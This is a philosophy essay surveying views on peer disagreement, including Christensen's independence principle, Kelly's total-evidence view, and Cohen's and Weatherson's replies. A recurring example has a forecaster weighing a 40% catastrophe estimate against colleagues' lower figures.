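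Both students have a statistic that would support 20% confidence by itself, and both have a sum that proves the answer is 15. The sum overrides the first student's statistic but not the second's. If people weighed a proof against everything else they knew, the proof would always outweigh the rest, and no drug could give them a reason to doubt their arithmetic. The second student's confidence can fall only if they stop relying fully on the sum.

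### Alicia's birthdays

Christensen, in *Formulating Independence* (2019), tries to make the principle precise. In the main example, a reliable source tells Alicia that Karla's birthday is in May if and only if Kayla's isn't. The source also tells her that either Kayla's birthday is in May or the twins Layla and Lola have theirs in May. Alicia concludes with 99% confidence that Karla's birthday isn't in May unless Layla's is. This follows because if Karla's is in May, then Kayla's isn't, so the twins' must be.

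Then Alicia learns that someone slipped her a drug before she started. The drug distorts this kind of reasoning, and people who take it are wrong about 30% of the conclusions they feel very sure of. Alicia has taken it at parties and made mistakes at the same rate. Her confidence in her conclusion falls to about 70%.

She can't get this figure from what the source told her, because that information still proves the conclusion. Instead, she treats herself as "a kind of measuring device". In these conditions, when the device indicates near certainty, the conclusion is true about 70% of the time. Christensen calls this figure her *independent hypothetical credence*. It is the probability of a claim, setting aside her reasoning for it, given that a thinker like her reached this credence in these conditions. He holds that her final credence should reflect this figure, and his own view is that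 the two should be equal.

The correction can also raise a credence. Suppose someone hoping for a dry hike studies the weather data and decides there is a 50% chance of rain. If they then learn that they are usually too optimistic about the weather, their independent hypothetical credence in rain will be above 50%.

This way of thinking avoids the probability formula's problem with logical truths. Suppose Alicia considers only the statement that *if* the two claims are true, then her conclusion is true. Under the formula, she would be certain of this statement whatever drugs she had taken, but Christensen thinks she should be about 70% confident. He accepts that, as a result, an independent hypothetical credence isn't an ordinary conditional probability.

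### Setting aside reasoning, not evidence

Setting aside the evidence that led to the disputed belief would sometimes rule out a good reason to worry less about the other person's answer. Suppose one of the friends knows that the other is bad at sums with 7s in them, and tonight's bill contains three 7s. The first friend has such a reason, but couldn't use it without considering the figures on the bill, which are the evidence for both answers.

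Christensen therefore sets aside a person's *reasoning* from the evidence to the conclusion. People may use facts about their reasoning, such as how long it took or whether they felt dizzy, but they can't assume that it was correct. If the forecaster knows that one colleague is careless with small samples, and the safeguard records cover only a few emergencies, the forecaster can give that colleague's 5% less weight. But the forecaster can't argue that safeguards fail 70% of the time and that anyone who got 5% must have missed this.

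When only part of a line of reasoning is in doubt, a person can set all of it aside and still be confident in what the rest of it supports. In another example, a doctor called Freny uses a blood test to rule out two diseases. Ruling out the first is simple, but ruling out the second takes complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that affects only complicated statistical thinking. She should stay confident that she was right to rule out the first disease, but not the second. Christensen gets this result by setting aside everything the test directly shows about either disease and asking how reliable Freny is at each kind of inference. Her simple inference is still reliable, so the fact that she made it supports its conclusion.

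This also helps with large questions, such as what killed the dinosaurs, where nobody could list all the relevant evidence. The forecaster doesn't need to decide which records and arguments to set aside, because any reasoning still trustworthy will count through its result.

The last version of the principle in *Formulating Independence* covers people who learn about a disagreement before they have a view, and so have no initial credence to treat like an instrument reading. Christensen suggests starting from the credence that their evidence directly supports, then asking how likely the claim is to be true if a similar thinker had reached that credence.

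Alicia's reading is the conclusion she actually reached, but in the last version the reading is the conclusion she *should* have reached. If the forecaster forgets the third step and gets 56%, the last version starts from whatever the records support, not from the 56%. That may be the right way to describe what the forecaster's evidence makes it rational to believe. But the forecaster can't use it as a procedure without noticing the mistake, because until then the 56% is all they have to work with.

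### Two kinds of bracketing

Finding an independent impression and applying the principle are almost opposite exercises.

| | To find the impression | To decide how far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The three steps (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7) | Rely on them | Set them aside |
| The fact that they gave 40% | This is the result | Use it |
| The colleagues' figures (5%, 5%, 10%) | Set them aside | Use them |

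When deciding what to believe, the forecaster asks how likely a catastrophe is, given that four people with equally good records have studied the chance of it and reached 40%, 5%, 5% and 10%. This question doesn't mention the steps. If a plain average is the right way to combine the figures, the answer is 15%.

The answer doesn't depend on which of the four figures is the forecaster's own. If the forecaster had got 5% and one of the colleagues 40%, the answer would still be 15%. A stranger who knew nothing about safeguards could work it out from the four figures and the four people's records.

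The forecaster's reasoning still affects the result, because without the 40% there would be only three readings, averaging about 7%. The forecaster reaches the 40% as a conclusion by working through the steps, then treats it as data when deciding what to believe.

The forecaster needs to do both exercises, in that order. If the colleagues' emails had already lowered the impression to 25%, the average would be about 11%, and the colleagues' opinions would have counted twice.

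### From independence to conciliationism

The principle doesn't by itself tell the forecaster to change anything. Christensen needs further premises to reach conciliationism. Applied to the forecaster, the argument goes like this:

1. The forecaster must judge how reliable the colleagues are on this question without relying on the three steps.
2. Judged in this way, the colleagues are very probably sincere, as well informed as the forecaster and as likely to have reasoned correctly.
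3. Someone with strong reasons to think this about other people must move substantially towards their credences.
4. So the forecaster must move substantially away from 40%.

Steadfast philosophers usually reject the independence premise. The premise about the colleagues is an ordinary factual claim, which would be false if, say, one of them had been drunk.

Christensen's premise about revision requires people to give way only *to the extent that* they have independent reason to think the other person is reliable. This differs from requiring them to give way *unless* they have independent reason to think themselves more reliable. Suppose a man in a foil hat says that nearly everyone is deluded, and that Elvis told him so from a waffle. He disputes so many of the forecaster's beliefs that, once those are set aside, hardly anything is left to show that he is the unreliable one. The "unless"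 version would therefore make the forecaster take him seriously. Under Christensen's version the forecaster can ignore him, because there is almost no independent reason to think he is reliable.

Someone could accept all this about reliability and still refuse to change their credence. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, treats the step from doubting one's reliability to changing one's belief as a separate claim, which some philosophers deny. They might allow the forecaster to say, "My figure is no more likely to be right than theirs, and I'm still 40% confident." Holding a belief that you think you ought not to hold is called *epistemic akrasia*. Justin regards the dispute as unresolved, but the forecaster does seem to be refusing to draw the obvious conclusion.

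### Absurd answers

Conciliationism seems to give the wrong result when the other person's answer is absurd. Lord (2014), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, describes a diner who checks the sum several times, in their head and on two calculators, and gets $43 every time. The friend seems to be just as careful but says they each owe $700, nearly ten times the total bill of $71.20. The diner shouldn't start to wonder whether the answer is somewhere in between. But the friend has always been just as good at these sums, so the only reason to distrust the friend tonight seems to be that the answer is $43.

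Christensen replies that the diner has another reason. When two competent people check a simple sum repeatedly on calculators and still disagree, something strange must have happened. One of them may be joking, lying, drugged or only pretending to check. The diner can rule out most of these explanations in their own case but not in the friend's. This argument doesn't rely on the result of the sum, and the diner could have made it before the bill arrived.

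It doesn't help when the friends each do the sum once in their heads, because the most likely explanation for their different answers is then an ordinary slip, which neither can rule out. It doesn't help the forecaster either, because sober and sincere people often reach figures as far apart as 5% and 40% on questions like this.

Repeated disagreement can also give you independent grounds for dismissing the other person's opinion. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs get 98% of facts right, while the other 1% get only 1% right. You know that yours is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it once, you should become much less confident in what yours says about that fact, but if the two disagree seventeen times in a row, the stranger's is almost certainly one of the bad ones.

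With yes-or-no questions and independent mistakes, this happens quickly. After one disagreement, your confidence in your almanac's answer should fall from 98% to about 60%. After three in a row, the stranger's almanac is more than 99% likely to be a bad one, and you can trust your own again without assuming that any particular answer in it is right.

### When citing one's reasons seems fine

Andrew Moon argues that it is sometimes reasonable to use the disputed belief itself to dismiss the person who disputes it. In his example, Boris hears from Cho, whom he knows to be reliable, that Peggy is at a party. Cho adds that if Peggy is at the party, Quinn is unreliable about where Peggy is. Boris then meets Quinn, who says that Peggy isn't there. Boris concludes from Cho's two claims that Quinn is unreliable about this, and ignores what Quinn says. This seems reasonable, but it relies on the belief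 that Peggy is at the party, which Quinn denies. Moon would add exceptions to the principle. One, as Justin reports, covers cases where a premise behind the disputed belief is about the other person's reliability.

Christensen thinks the principle doesn't need exceptions, because Boris can get the same result from facts about his evidence. A source he knows to be reliable made a claim, and someone he knows nothing about denied it. The source had also warned him not to trust that person if the claim was true. People who form beliefs in this way are usually right, and Boris can see this without assuming that Peggy is at the party.

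Lord objects to this whole strategy. In his main example, you live at 10 Maple Street, which still gets post for a former tenant, Adams. Priscilla, who sorts the post, believes that Adams lives there. You know that only you and your roommate do. Lord accepts that you could dismiss Priscilla's belief just by noting that you have more evidence than she does. But he finds it bizarre that you may say you have more evidence but not what it is. He imagines a referee who lets you make the general point but blows a whistle as soon as you start listing your reasons.

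Christensen also considers limiting the principle to disagreements between peers. The principle would then not apply to Priscilla's case, but it would also no longer explain why a student can't dismiss a professor by saying, "I think you're wrong, so you must be." Explaining what is wrong with such dogmatism was the main reason for adopting the principle.

Christensen replies by distinguishing deciding whose judgment to trust from explaining how the other person went wrong. Once you have independent grounds for trusting your own reasoning, you can use that reasoning to explain Priscilla's mistake. So it is natural to list your reasons, but this doesn't show that they are what entitles you to dismiss her.

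He also tests this on an example from Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving. You are taking a maths test that contains decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. You are about to choose C when you notice that it counts a 2 twice, so you choose A. Your friend, who is equally good at these tests, chooses C. It seems fair to say that your friend fell for the decoy. Christensen then changes the test so that correct answers that only look like decoys are as common as real decoys. In past disagreements of this kind, your friend has been right as often as you have. Now you can't dismiss your friend's answer, although your reasoning about the 2 is the same. So that reasoning can't have entitled you to dismiss it the first time.

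This reply to Lord is convincing but doesn't cover everything. Lord also imagines a roommate who has seen all the same evidence about the flat, is sober and sincere, and still thinks Adams lives there. He thinks you could dismiss the roommate's opinion too, just because your evidence is so good. Most people would probably suspect something was wrong with the roommate, which is Christensen's explanation. Despite the word "obituary" in his subtitle, Lord doesn't claim to have refuted conciliationism, only the attempt to derive it from an independence principle.

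### One calculation or every calculation

"The reasoning behind my belief" could mean one particular episode of thinking or any reasoning that leads from the same evidence to the same conclusion. Han van Wietmarschen thinks the principle should cover only the episode. If two equally good students disagree about a quick sum, this suggests that one of them slipped on this occasion, not that either is bad at sums.

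Van Wietmarschen concludes that the student who got the answer right still has justification for believing it, because the problem itself supports it. But the student's belief is no longer justified, because it rests on thinking the student now has reason to distrust. Philosophers call the first kind of justification *propositional* and the second *doxastic*. Someone who has strong evidence that a suspect is guilty, but believes it only out of dislike, has propositional justification without doxastic justification. The distinction wouldn't let the forecaster keep the 40%, since van Wietmarschen still thinks people in this position should suspend judgment.

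Christensen replies with the example of a pilot who, like Aisha, may be short of oxygen. The thin air gives her reason to doubt any calculation she might make from her gauges, including ones she hasn't started. The person who dislikes the suspect could think through the evidence and come to believe rationally that the suspect is guilty, but nobody with the pilot's evidence could rationally be confident that there is enough fuel. It is therefore odd to say that her evidence makes it rational to believe there is enough.

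Brauer (2023), in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, bases a dilemma on a similar ambiguity. Brauer argues that the principle is false if it covers a *type* of reasoning and extremely weak if it covers only a *token*, meaning one particular instance. On the token reading, the forecaster could go through the three steps again, get 40% again and cite the second calculation against the colleagues, because it isn't the one that originally produced the figure.

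Christensen argues that rechecking is still useful even though the principle covers the whole type. Getting the same answer twice is new evidence that the first calculation was reliable, and a person can use this fact without assuming that the calculation was correct. This works well for slips but less well for the forecaster, because someone who has the wrong idea about safeguards will probably choose 0.7 both times.

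### Too little common ground

Some disagreements are so wide that setting aside the disputed claims may leave too little to judge anyone's reliability. Adam Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about many related moral, religious and factual questions. He suggests that once Ann sets all of these aside, there is no fact about how reliable she takes Beth to be. Conciliationism would then not require Ann to revise her view.

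Christensen isn't sure about this, because Ann may still know that Beth is intelligent and honest and has heard the main arguments. He also thinks the pressure to revise should weaken gradually as a disagreement gets wider. His version of the revision premise has this result, because it requires less revision from Ann when she has less independent evidence of Beth's reliability.

This makes the principle least demanding where people disagree most. A colleague who disputes only the chance that the safeguards fail still shares plenty of common ground with the forecaster. They might agree on 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two steps, so the colleague's 5% would imply that the safeguards have about a 9% chance of failing. But if they also disagreed about how institutions behave, which past disasters are relevant and whose predictions have come true, the forecaster would have little independent reason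 to trust the colleague and could stay much closer to 40%. Two groups with completely different outlooks could ignore each other in this way for years.

### Doubts about one's doubts

Sometimes people have reason to distrust the thinking they would use to assess their own reliability. Christensen imagines Hui, who takes a drug that damages both her logic and her ability to allow for the effects of drugs. She could trust her first thought or ignore it because of the drug, but either policy relies on reasoning the drug may have damaged. Christensen doesn't know what Hui should believe.

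A more ordinary example is Isaac, who is sure that his country's president is a habitual liar. He also loathes the president and knows that this may distort his judgment. But his loathing may also distort his view of how biased he is and how reliable the president's supporters are. A forecaster terrified of a catastrophe has the same difficulty. Christensen thinks these further doubts should make Isaac less confident, but he can't say by how much. In *Disagreement*, an interview with Richard Marshall, he admitted that he still had no formulation of the principle he was happy with.

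### Does conciliationism undermine itself?

Many able philosophers reject conciliationism, so the view seems to require its own supporters to lose confidence in it. Christensen's *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013) argues that if this made conciliationism untenable, the same problem would affect almost every view of disagreement, and many other views that require people to respond to evidence of their own mistakes.

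He gave Marshall an example of how easily this happens. Suppose you come to believe something after thinking about it for a few minutes while high. Then you learn that a hundred sober, better-informed people have thought about it for a long time and all rejected it. Surely you should give up the belief. But the belief could have been the principle that people should give up their beliefs in situations like this. The principle would then require you to stop believing it, but that doesn't make it false.

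Christensen accepts that disagreement about conciliationism is still a reason to doubt it. He told Marshall that he was probably "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be". He seems to be in much the same position as the forecaster. His own reasoning strongly favours conciliationism, but his respect for other philosophers should make him less sure of it.

Elga's solution is to exempt conciliationism from its own requirement, though critics call this arbitrary. In a recent paper that Justin discusses, Dixon argues that the problem almost certainly has no solution. According to Dixon, conciliationists should suspend belief in their view because their peers reject it, and any argument they give in its defence will rely on something else that some peers reject.

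Justin replies that people who disagree need not suspend belief if they adjust their credences by degrees. For example, if eight of ten peers gave conciliationism a credence of 0.9 and the other two gave it 0.1, the average would be 0.74, which might be enough for belief. So conciliationism doesn't have to undermine itself. But this reply works only if most peers favour conciliationism, and Justin describes the view's reception in recent years as largely negative.

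### What an impression is worth

If the principle is right, an impression is information about the person who has it. The 40% shows what a forecaster with this training and these habits concluded from the records. How much it shows about the catastrophe depends on how reliable such conclusions are. If events to which the forecaster gave about a 40% chance had happened only a quarter of the time, the impression would suggest a chance of about 25%, even before anyone heard from the colleagues. A forecaster who had already lowered the impression to allow for this track record shouldn't lower it again for the same reason.

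Feeling sure of an impression is a reason to trust it only if the feeling is a sign of being right, and Alicia felt perfectly clear-headed. Even if an impression is rational, that doesn't settle how much it should count. In an example from Marshall's interview, two forecasters have the same weather data, but one expects rain and the other doesn't. An oracle who knows which opinions are rational, but not what the weather will be, tells them that both opinions were perfectly rational. If the forecasters have been right equally often in past disagreements, each should still become less confident. So Barnett may be right that Basil's impression is rational and Sage's isn't, but this gives neither of them a reason to trust their own answer.

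People also can't use their own impressions as a check on themselves. If you get $43, learning that a reliable friend also got $43 should make you more confident. But as Christensen observes, noticing that *you* got $43 shouldn't, because you have already taken that reasoning into account. Similarly, the forecaster can't count the fact that they gave 40% as a further reason to believe it, in addition to the three steps.

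A track record can't be the only basis for trusting one's own thinking, because nobody has one for a catastrophe that has never happened. The forecaster has to rely on results from similar questions, and some thinkers may have no evidence about their reliability at all. Christensen, like Huemer, finds it plausible that people may trust their own thinking to some degree by default. But they can no longer rely on this default once they have good evidence that others are just as reliable, as the forecaster does about the three colleagues.

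Even if the forecaster read the records perfectly and all three colleagues misread them, the forecaster can't count that as a reason to trust the 40% more.

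## Kelly's total-evidence view

Thomas Kelly thinks it matters who read the records correctly. He has defended two versions of this idea. On the first, the colleagues' opinions give the forecaster no good reason to move from 40%. On the second, they do give a reason, but the records still count too.

### The 2005 position

Kelly argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that once people have examined the evidence on a question thoroughly, a peer's disagreement doesn't by itself make it irrational for them to keep their view. The usual argument against this appeals to symmetry. If two people are equally intelligent, careful and well informed, neither seems to have grounds for preferring their own answer. Kelly replied that two equally good judges of evidence may still differ in how well they judge it on a given occasion, just as two equally good chess players don't always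 draw. If one of them has read the evidence correctly this time, that is a relevant difference between them.

He supported this with a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem, which divides decision theorists into two camps. Suppose a tyrant killed everyone in one camp. All the surviving experts would agree, but nobody should find that impressive. Now suppose there had never been a second camp, because everyone who studied the problem happened to find the same arguments more convincing. Kelly thought that a student in that world should believe exactly what a student in ours should, since the arguments are the same. This case is much less persuasive than the one about the tyrant. The murders are not evidence of which arguments are better, but if hundreds of capable people had weighed the arguments separately and all reached the same conclusion, that would be some evidence.

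Kelly also worried about double-counting. Suppose a colleague thinks the catastrophe is unlikely because of the safeguard records, and the forecaster has read the same records. If the forecaster counts both the records and the colleague's opinion as evidence, the records seem to be counted twice. The colleague wouldn't list their own opinion as a further reason. Kelly compared this to car insurance. Insurers care about a driver's age because teenagers tend to be reckless, but an insurer who knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove would no longer need to consider age. Similarly, perhaps someone who has the evidence doesn't need a peer's opinion of it.

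He didn't think this was decisive. He added that even if a peer's opinion does count, the original evidence still counts too, so suspending judgment needn't be the right response.

### The 2010 position

That last point became the centre of his later view. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011, abridged from a 2010 paper), Kelly gives up the idea that someone who has read the evidence correctly can ignore everyone else. His example is a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture alone and is rightly almost certain of it. She shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time, and each examines it carefully and rejects it. Although the proof is sound, it would be unreasonable for her to stay almost certain once the whole profession has rejected it. And if all the rejections together give her reason to be less confident, the first must have given her a little. Otherwise she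 could disregard each rejection in turn and never have reason to become less confident.

The colleagues' verdicts are misleading evidence, but people have to take account of misleading evidence too, because they can't be certain which evidence is misleading.

On the *total-evidence view*, the rational credence depends on both the core evidence and the testimonial evidence. Kelly gives no formula for combining them and thinks there is no general answer to which matters more. If a dinner guest announces that each person's share is $450, more than the whole bill, what the others know about the bill far outweighs the guest's opinion, however good at sums the guest usually is. In other cases the opinions far outweigh the core evidence. Richard Feldman had earlier argued that peers who disagree should suspend judgment, but Feldman (2009) concludes that there is no true general principle about disagreement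 beyond the requirement to follow one's evidence.

### Against equal weight

Kelly argues against the *equal weight view*, a strict form of conciliationism on which people should give a peer's credence exactly as much weight as their own. The forecaster who averages the four figures follows this view.

Suppose two peers study the same large body of evidence. One arrives at a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis and the other at 0.8, and the evidence supports 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly agrees that the second peer should lower their credence a lot and that the first should raise theirs a little. But he finds it implausible that they should move equally far, when the first judged the evidence correctly and the second badly overestimated its support for the hypothesis.

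Once they have talked, they have the original evidence and the facts that one of them responded to it with 0.2 and the other with 0.8. The two opinions are about equally strong and point in opposite directions. Kelly thinks they pull the answer towards the middle, rather than cancelling out and leaving the 0.2 that the original evidence supports, because more of the total evidence now favours having no firm view. Both people should therefore end up between 0.2 and 0.5. On the equal weight view, by contrast, the original evidence no longer makes any difference, and they would have to settle on 0.5 even if it had supported 0.8 or 0.99.

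In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but both peers misjudge it, one at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They share their credences and average them to 0.8. On the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both of them. Kelly, who credits the objection to Aaron Bronfman, doubts that peers can arrive at a rational belief so easily.

A defender of averaging could say that it is necessary for a reasonable credence but not sufficient, because people must also start from a reasonable one. That avoids endorsing 0.8, but it creates a problem when the peers start at 0.2 and 0.8. After averaging, they have the same evidence and the same credence of 0.5, yet that credence would be reasonable for one of them and unreasonable for the other.

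Christensen replies more modestly that averaging is meant to take proper account of one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and not to correct every earlier mistake. In *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, Cohen illustrates this with someone who believes, because of a Ouija board, that London is in France, and then learns that Obama is in London. It would be consistent for them to conclude that Obama is in France, but they should drop the belief about London instead. Similarly, someone whose credence is 0.7 makes a further mistake if they learn that a peer's is 0.9 and don't change their own, but it doesn't follow that 0.8 is right. Cohen thinks a drawback of this reply is that it leaves open what a mistaken person should believe, whereas on Kelly's view they should believe whatever their total evidence supports.

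Kelly also asks what happens when the number of peers shrinks to one. If two people's opinions make the evidence behind them irrelevant, it is hard to see why one person's shouldn't. But then a competent person who reads the evidence and arrives at 0.7 ought to be at 0.7 simply because they are, and would have been just as reasonable at 0.6. (This assumes that people's own opinions are evidence for them, which Christensen largely denies.)

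His last argument is about why opinions are evidence at all. Red litmus paper is evidence of acid because the two reliably go together, and a good weather forecaster's prediction is evidence of rain for the same reason. Kelly asks why, if both kinds of evidence work in the same way, opinions should count for everything and the other evidence for nothing. A conciliationist can answer that the colleagues' figures, unlike a strip of litmus paper, are attempts to sum up the rest of the evidence, in this case the records. A summary can make the original redundant, at least for someone who can't read the original any better than the people who summarised it.

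### Two forecasters at 40%

Kelly's view can distinguish between people whom Christensen's independence principle treats alike. Suppose the forecaster's estimate of 40% is sound, and the records show that safeguards failed in seven out of ten emergencies. A second forecaster studies a similar catastrophe in another country, where the records show that safeguards *held* in seven out of ten emergencies. This forecaster misreads the column headings and also uses 0.7 as the chance of failure. The right calculation would have been 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 17%. Each forecaster has three equally trusted colleagues who have seen the same records as that forecaster and reached estimates of 5%, 5% and 10%.

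With both calculations set aside, the two situations look the same, so under Christensen's principle both forecasters should end up at 15%.

On Kelly's view, the first forecaster's rational credence is higher, because the first set of records supports a higher figure. Kelly gives no weights, but suppose for illustration that the records count as much as one person's opinion. Adding a fifth figure of 40% then raises the first forecaster's average to 20%. For the second forecaster, adding 17% leaves the average at about 15%.

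This can happen only if the two forecasters have different records. If they had the same records and had heard the same opinions, their total evidence would be the same, and Kelly assumes for the sake of argument that a body of evidence supports only one credence in any given claim. So on his view, reasoning well doesn't by itself entitle the first forecaster to a different credence. If the records support 40%, the three colleagues who misread them should move up to 20% too.

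### Whether anyone can tell

The second forecaster feels as sure as the first, and neither can tell by introspection which of them has made the mistake, so it is hard to see how the first could be entitled to a higher figure.

Kelly (2010), the full version of the paper, illustrates this objection with thermometers. If two equally reliable thermometers show 68 and 72 degrees, it would be silly to trust the 68 because it came from yours. That would still be silly if yours happened to be working and the other was broken, as long as you had no way of knowing. Kelly first replies that, unlike someone reading two thermometers, peers who have compared notes can examine the reasoning behind each other's conclusions. If someone defends a confident claim with bad arguments, the listener has observed the faulty reasoning.

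But a person can look inside two thermometers and still not know which is broken, and the same might be true of two people's readings of the evidence. Kelly's main answer is that people who read the evidence correctly are usually better justified in thinking they have done so than people who misread it. They often get it right because they *recognise* what the evidence supports, and nobody can recognise something without having justification for believing it. Someone who misreads the evidence hasn't recognised what it supports. Nor does recognition always depend on further evidence about one's own reliability. For example, a person can see that everything they know supports the claim that the sun is larger than the moon, even though no evidence is left over to confirm that it does.

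Cohen replies that the first forecaster loses this recognition once three equally reliable people have disagreed. To recognise something is to know it, and the forecaster no longer knows that 40% was the right reading. If the forecaster did still know, they could ignore their colleagues altogether, which Kelly now rejects. Cohen adds that being better justified than somebody else isn't enough. You might have better grounds for trusting your thermometer than your neighbour has for trusting theirs, and still know nothing about how well your neighbour's is working.

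Cohen seems right that the forecaster no longer *knows*, but someone can lose knowledge without losing all justification. After one colleague rejects her proof, the mathematician can still go through it and see that each line follows from the last. It would be odd if this counted for no more than the colleague's mistake. The colleague may feel equally certain, but Kelly denies that two people who feel the same must be equally justified. This defence works better for proofs than for forecasts, because nobody can see that 0.7 is the right chance of failure the way they can see that a line of a proof follows.

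Adam Elga has a different argument against favouring one's own reading. Suppose that whenever you and a friend disagree, you may be 70% confident that the friend is wrong. After enough disagreements you would be nearly certain that you were the better judge, even though nobody had checked either of you. Kelly agrees that this is absurd, but thinks it is a problem only for people who favour their own opinions just because they are their own. He thinks your confidence should depend on the evidence in each case, and that sometimes you should think you are probably the one who is wrong.

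Kelly does accept that people can sometimes demote a peer because of their disagreements alone. In his example, a member of your seminar seems sensible at the first meeting but then gives one flimsy argument after another. By the end of the semester, you can reasonably stop regarding this person as a peer, provided the arguments really were flimsy and you weren't just too dogmatic to appreciate them.

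### As peers multiply

With enough peers, the total-evidence view gives almost the same results as the equal weight view. The records stay the same size while every new opinion adds to the testimonial evidence. If the records count for as much as one opinion, they make up a fifth of the total evidence when there are four opinions, but less than a hundredth when there are a hundred.

Kelly accepts that, on his view, if infinitely many peers divided evenly, they should all suspend judgment, even if the core evidence supported one side. He also accepts that if many reliable people independently committed the same fallacy, they could reasonably believe its conclusion once they had compared notes, although none of them had a good argument for it. He objects to the idea that two people could reach a reasonable belief this way, but thinks the objection gets weaker as the number of people grows.

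So Kelly doesn't escape Elga's worry that a person with 99 peers leaves only a hundredth of the decision to their own thinking. But he reduces it, because these results assume that the peers reached their opinions independently. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that nearly everyone of his generation who had trained at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while most of those who had trained at Harvard rejected it, and he couldn't believe that this was an accident. Kelly points out that when students believe something because their teacher does, their belief adds nothing to the evidence that the teacher's belief already provides.

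Ninety-nine colleagues might therefore amount to three or four separate opinions, and the records would still count for a good deal. Supporters of the equal weight view can make the same correction, though, so it doesn't favour Kelly's view over theirs.

### Whether a judgment screens off its evidence

A summary makes the original redundant only if it captures everything in the original that bears on the question. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) asks whether a judgment makes the evidence behind it redundant in this way.

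One fact *screens off* another if, once you know the first, the second makes no further difference. Detectives look for a suspect's fingerprints because fingerprints show that the suspect was at the scene. If they already know that the suspect was there, the prints add nothing. Let A be the suspect's guilt, B the fingerprints and C the suspect's presence at the scene. Then:

Pr(A | B) > Pr(A), but Pr(A | B and C) = Pr(A | C)

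A forecaster who has read the records and reached 40% has both the records and the judgment. Counting both looks like double-counting, since the judgment came from the records. Ignoring the records looks wrong, because the forecaster has them. And the judgment must have some evidential value, since other people who heard about it would rightly treat it as evidence. Weatherson observes that all three thoughts can be true if judgments screen off the evidence behind them. The impression then takes the place of the records, and the forecaster needs only the four figures.

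The evidence could also screen off the judgment, making the judgment irrelevant. Kelly suggested this in 2005 with the example of the teenage driver. On his later view, neither screens off the other.

Weatherson argues that Elga's equal weight view requires judgments to screen off evidence. Otherwise people could look at the evidence again, see that their peer had misapplied it and conclude that this person wasn't a peer. He thinks Christensen's conclusions about drugged reasoners require it too, because learning about a drug can cast doubt on a proof only if people have just their own judgment that the conclusion follows to go on. Christensen says he sets aside reasoning, not evidence, but in these cases the evidence still counts only through the result a person reached.

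Weatherson thinks that judgments don't screen off evidence. Roger White compares someone who weighs evidence that rational people could take either way with someone who swallows a pill that produces a true belief half the time. White claims that the first person has no better chance of being right. Weatherson replies that the first person can defend the belief, fit it together with others and say what would be a reason to give it up.

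Knowing when to give up a belief helps the forecaster. If engineers replace the safeguards next month, someone who kept only the four figures won't know how far to change the 15%, but the forecaster can go back to the 0.7 and revise it. So the forecaster should keep the records even if the figures screen them off for today's credence. Conciliationists can agree, because whether one fact screens off another depends on what else a person knows.

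The drug cases remain a problem for Kelly. The mathematician's proof would outweigh any number of sceptical colleagues if it kept its full force, so Kelly needs it to lose some, but not all, of that force. He says it should lose some because she can't be certain she has read it correctly, but he offers no way to work out how much.

### Nearly equal weight

Stewart Cohen agrees with Kelly that people should follow their total evidence, but argues that doing so leads back to something very close to the equal weight view. He starts with two reasonable peers whose evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.7 in a hypothesis. Each holds a different one, and both know that either is permissible. Kelly thinks neither has to change their credence. Cohen replies that the two credences may be equally rational but can't be equally accurate. If the hypothesis is true, 0.7 is closer to the truth,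 and if it is false, 0.6 is. Neither peer has any reason to think their own credence is the closer one, so they should split the difference.

Suppose, as Kelly claims, that people shouldn't split the difference with a peer who has been unreasonable. Then what they should do depends on whether the peer has been reasonable, and Cohen thinks their evidence doesn't settle that. The right response would therefore depend on something beyond their evidence, but both sides agree that it depends only on their evidence. Cohen concludes that people who have read the evidence correctly should split the difference whether or not the peer has been reasonable.

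Kelly can reply that people who recognise what the evidence supports do have some evidence that their peer has made a mistake. So the argument is only as strong as Cohen's claim that people no longer recognise what the evidence supports once they learn of the disagreement.

Cohen is less sure what the mistaken person should do. In the case of 0.2 and 0.8, the person at 0.8 has evidence that supports 0.2, and their peer is also at 0.2. Perhaps this person should move to 0.2, while the one who was right moves up to 0.5. Cohen admits some readers will find this odd, but points out that only the person who was right has received misleading evidence. He also sketches how both could be rational at 0.5, if the mistaken person's general reliability lends some support to 0.8.

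The "almost" in Cohen's title allows for what Jennifer Lackey calls personal information. The forecaster can be surer of their own sobriety, alertness and sincerity than of their colleagues', and so can give the 40% slightly more than a quarter of the weight. If it had 28% of the weight and each of the other figures had 24%, the result would be 16% instead of 15%.

Cohen also corrects a mistake people can make when they meet peers one at a time. Someone with a credence of 0.9 who splits the difference with a peer at 0.1, and then with another at 0.7, ends up at 0.6. Meeting the same peers in the opposite order leads to 0.45. The order shouldn't matter, so the right method is to average all the original credences, which gives about 0.57. People can do this only if they remember where they and the others started, which is another reason to keep a record of impressions.

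### Respecting all the evidence

In *Respecting All the Evidence* (2015), Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz propose a principle they call Evidential Calibration. Under this principle, if your evidence favours one answer over its denial, your credence in that answer should equal your expected reliability at judging such evidence. The core evidence determines which answer to favour, and the higher-order evidence determines how confident to be.

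Suppose Basil and Sage have taken a milder drug that leaves people right three times out of four. Basil correctly gets p, and Sage mistakenly gets not-p. If each relied on their own result, Basil would be 75% confident of p and Sage only 25%. Under Evidential Calibration, both should be 75% confident of p, because the problem supports p.

This is close to Kelly's view, since a mistaken result doesn't change what a person ought to believe. But if two peers disagree about a yes-or-no question and each is as likely as the other to be right, their expected reliability is 50%, so both should have a credence of 0.5 whichever answer the evidence favours. In such cases, the principle supports equal weight. It also has the same drawback as the last version of Christensen's principle, since Sage can't follow it without finding the slip.

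### What the impression contributes

On the total-evidence view, the forecaster's reasons for taking the catastrophe seriously are the records and the arguments, and the 40% is the forecaster's response to them, which can be good or bad. The second forecaster misread the column headings, so the records don't support 40%, no matter how carefully that forecaster set aside the colleagues' opinions. This fits Barnett's view that an impression can be rational or irrational.

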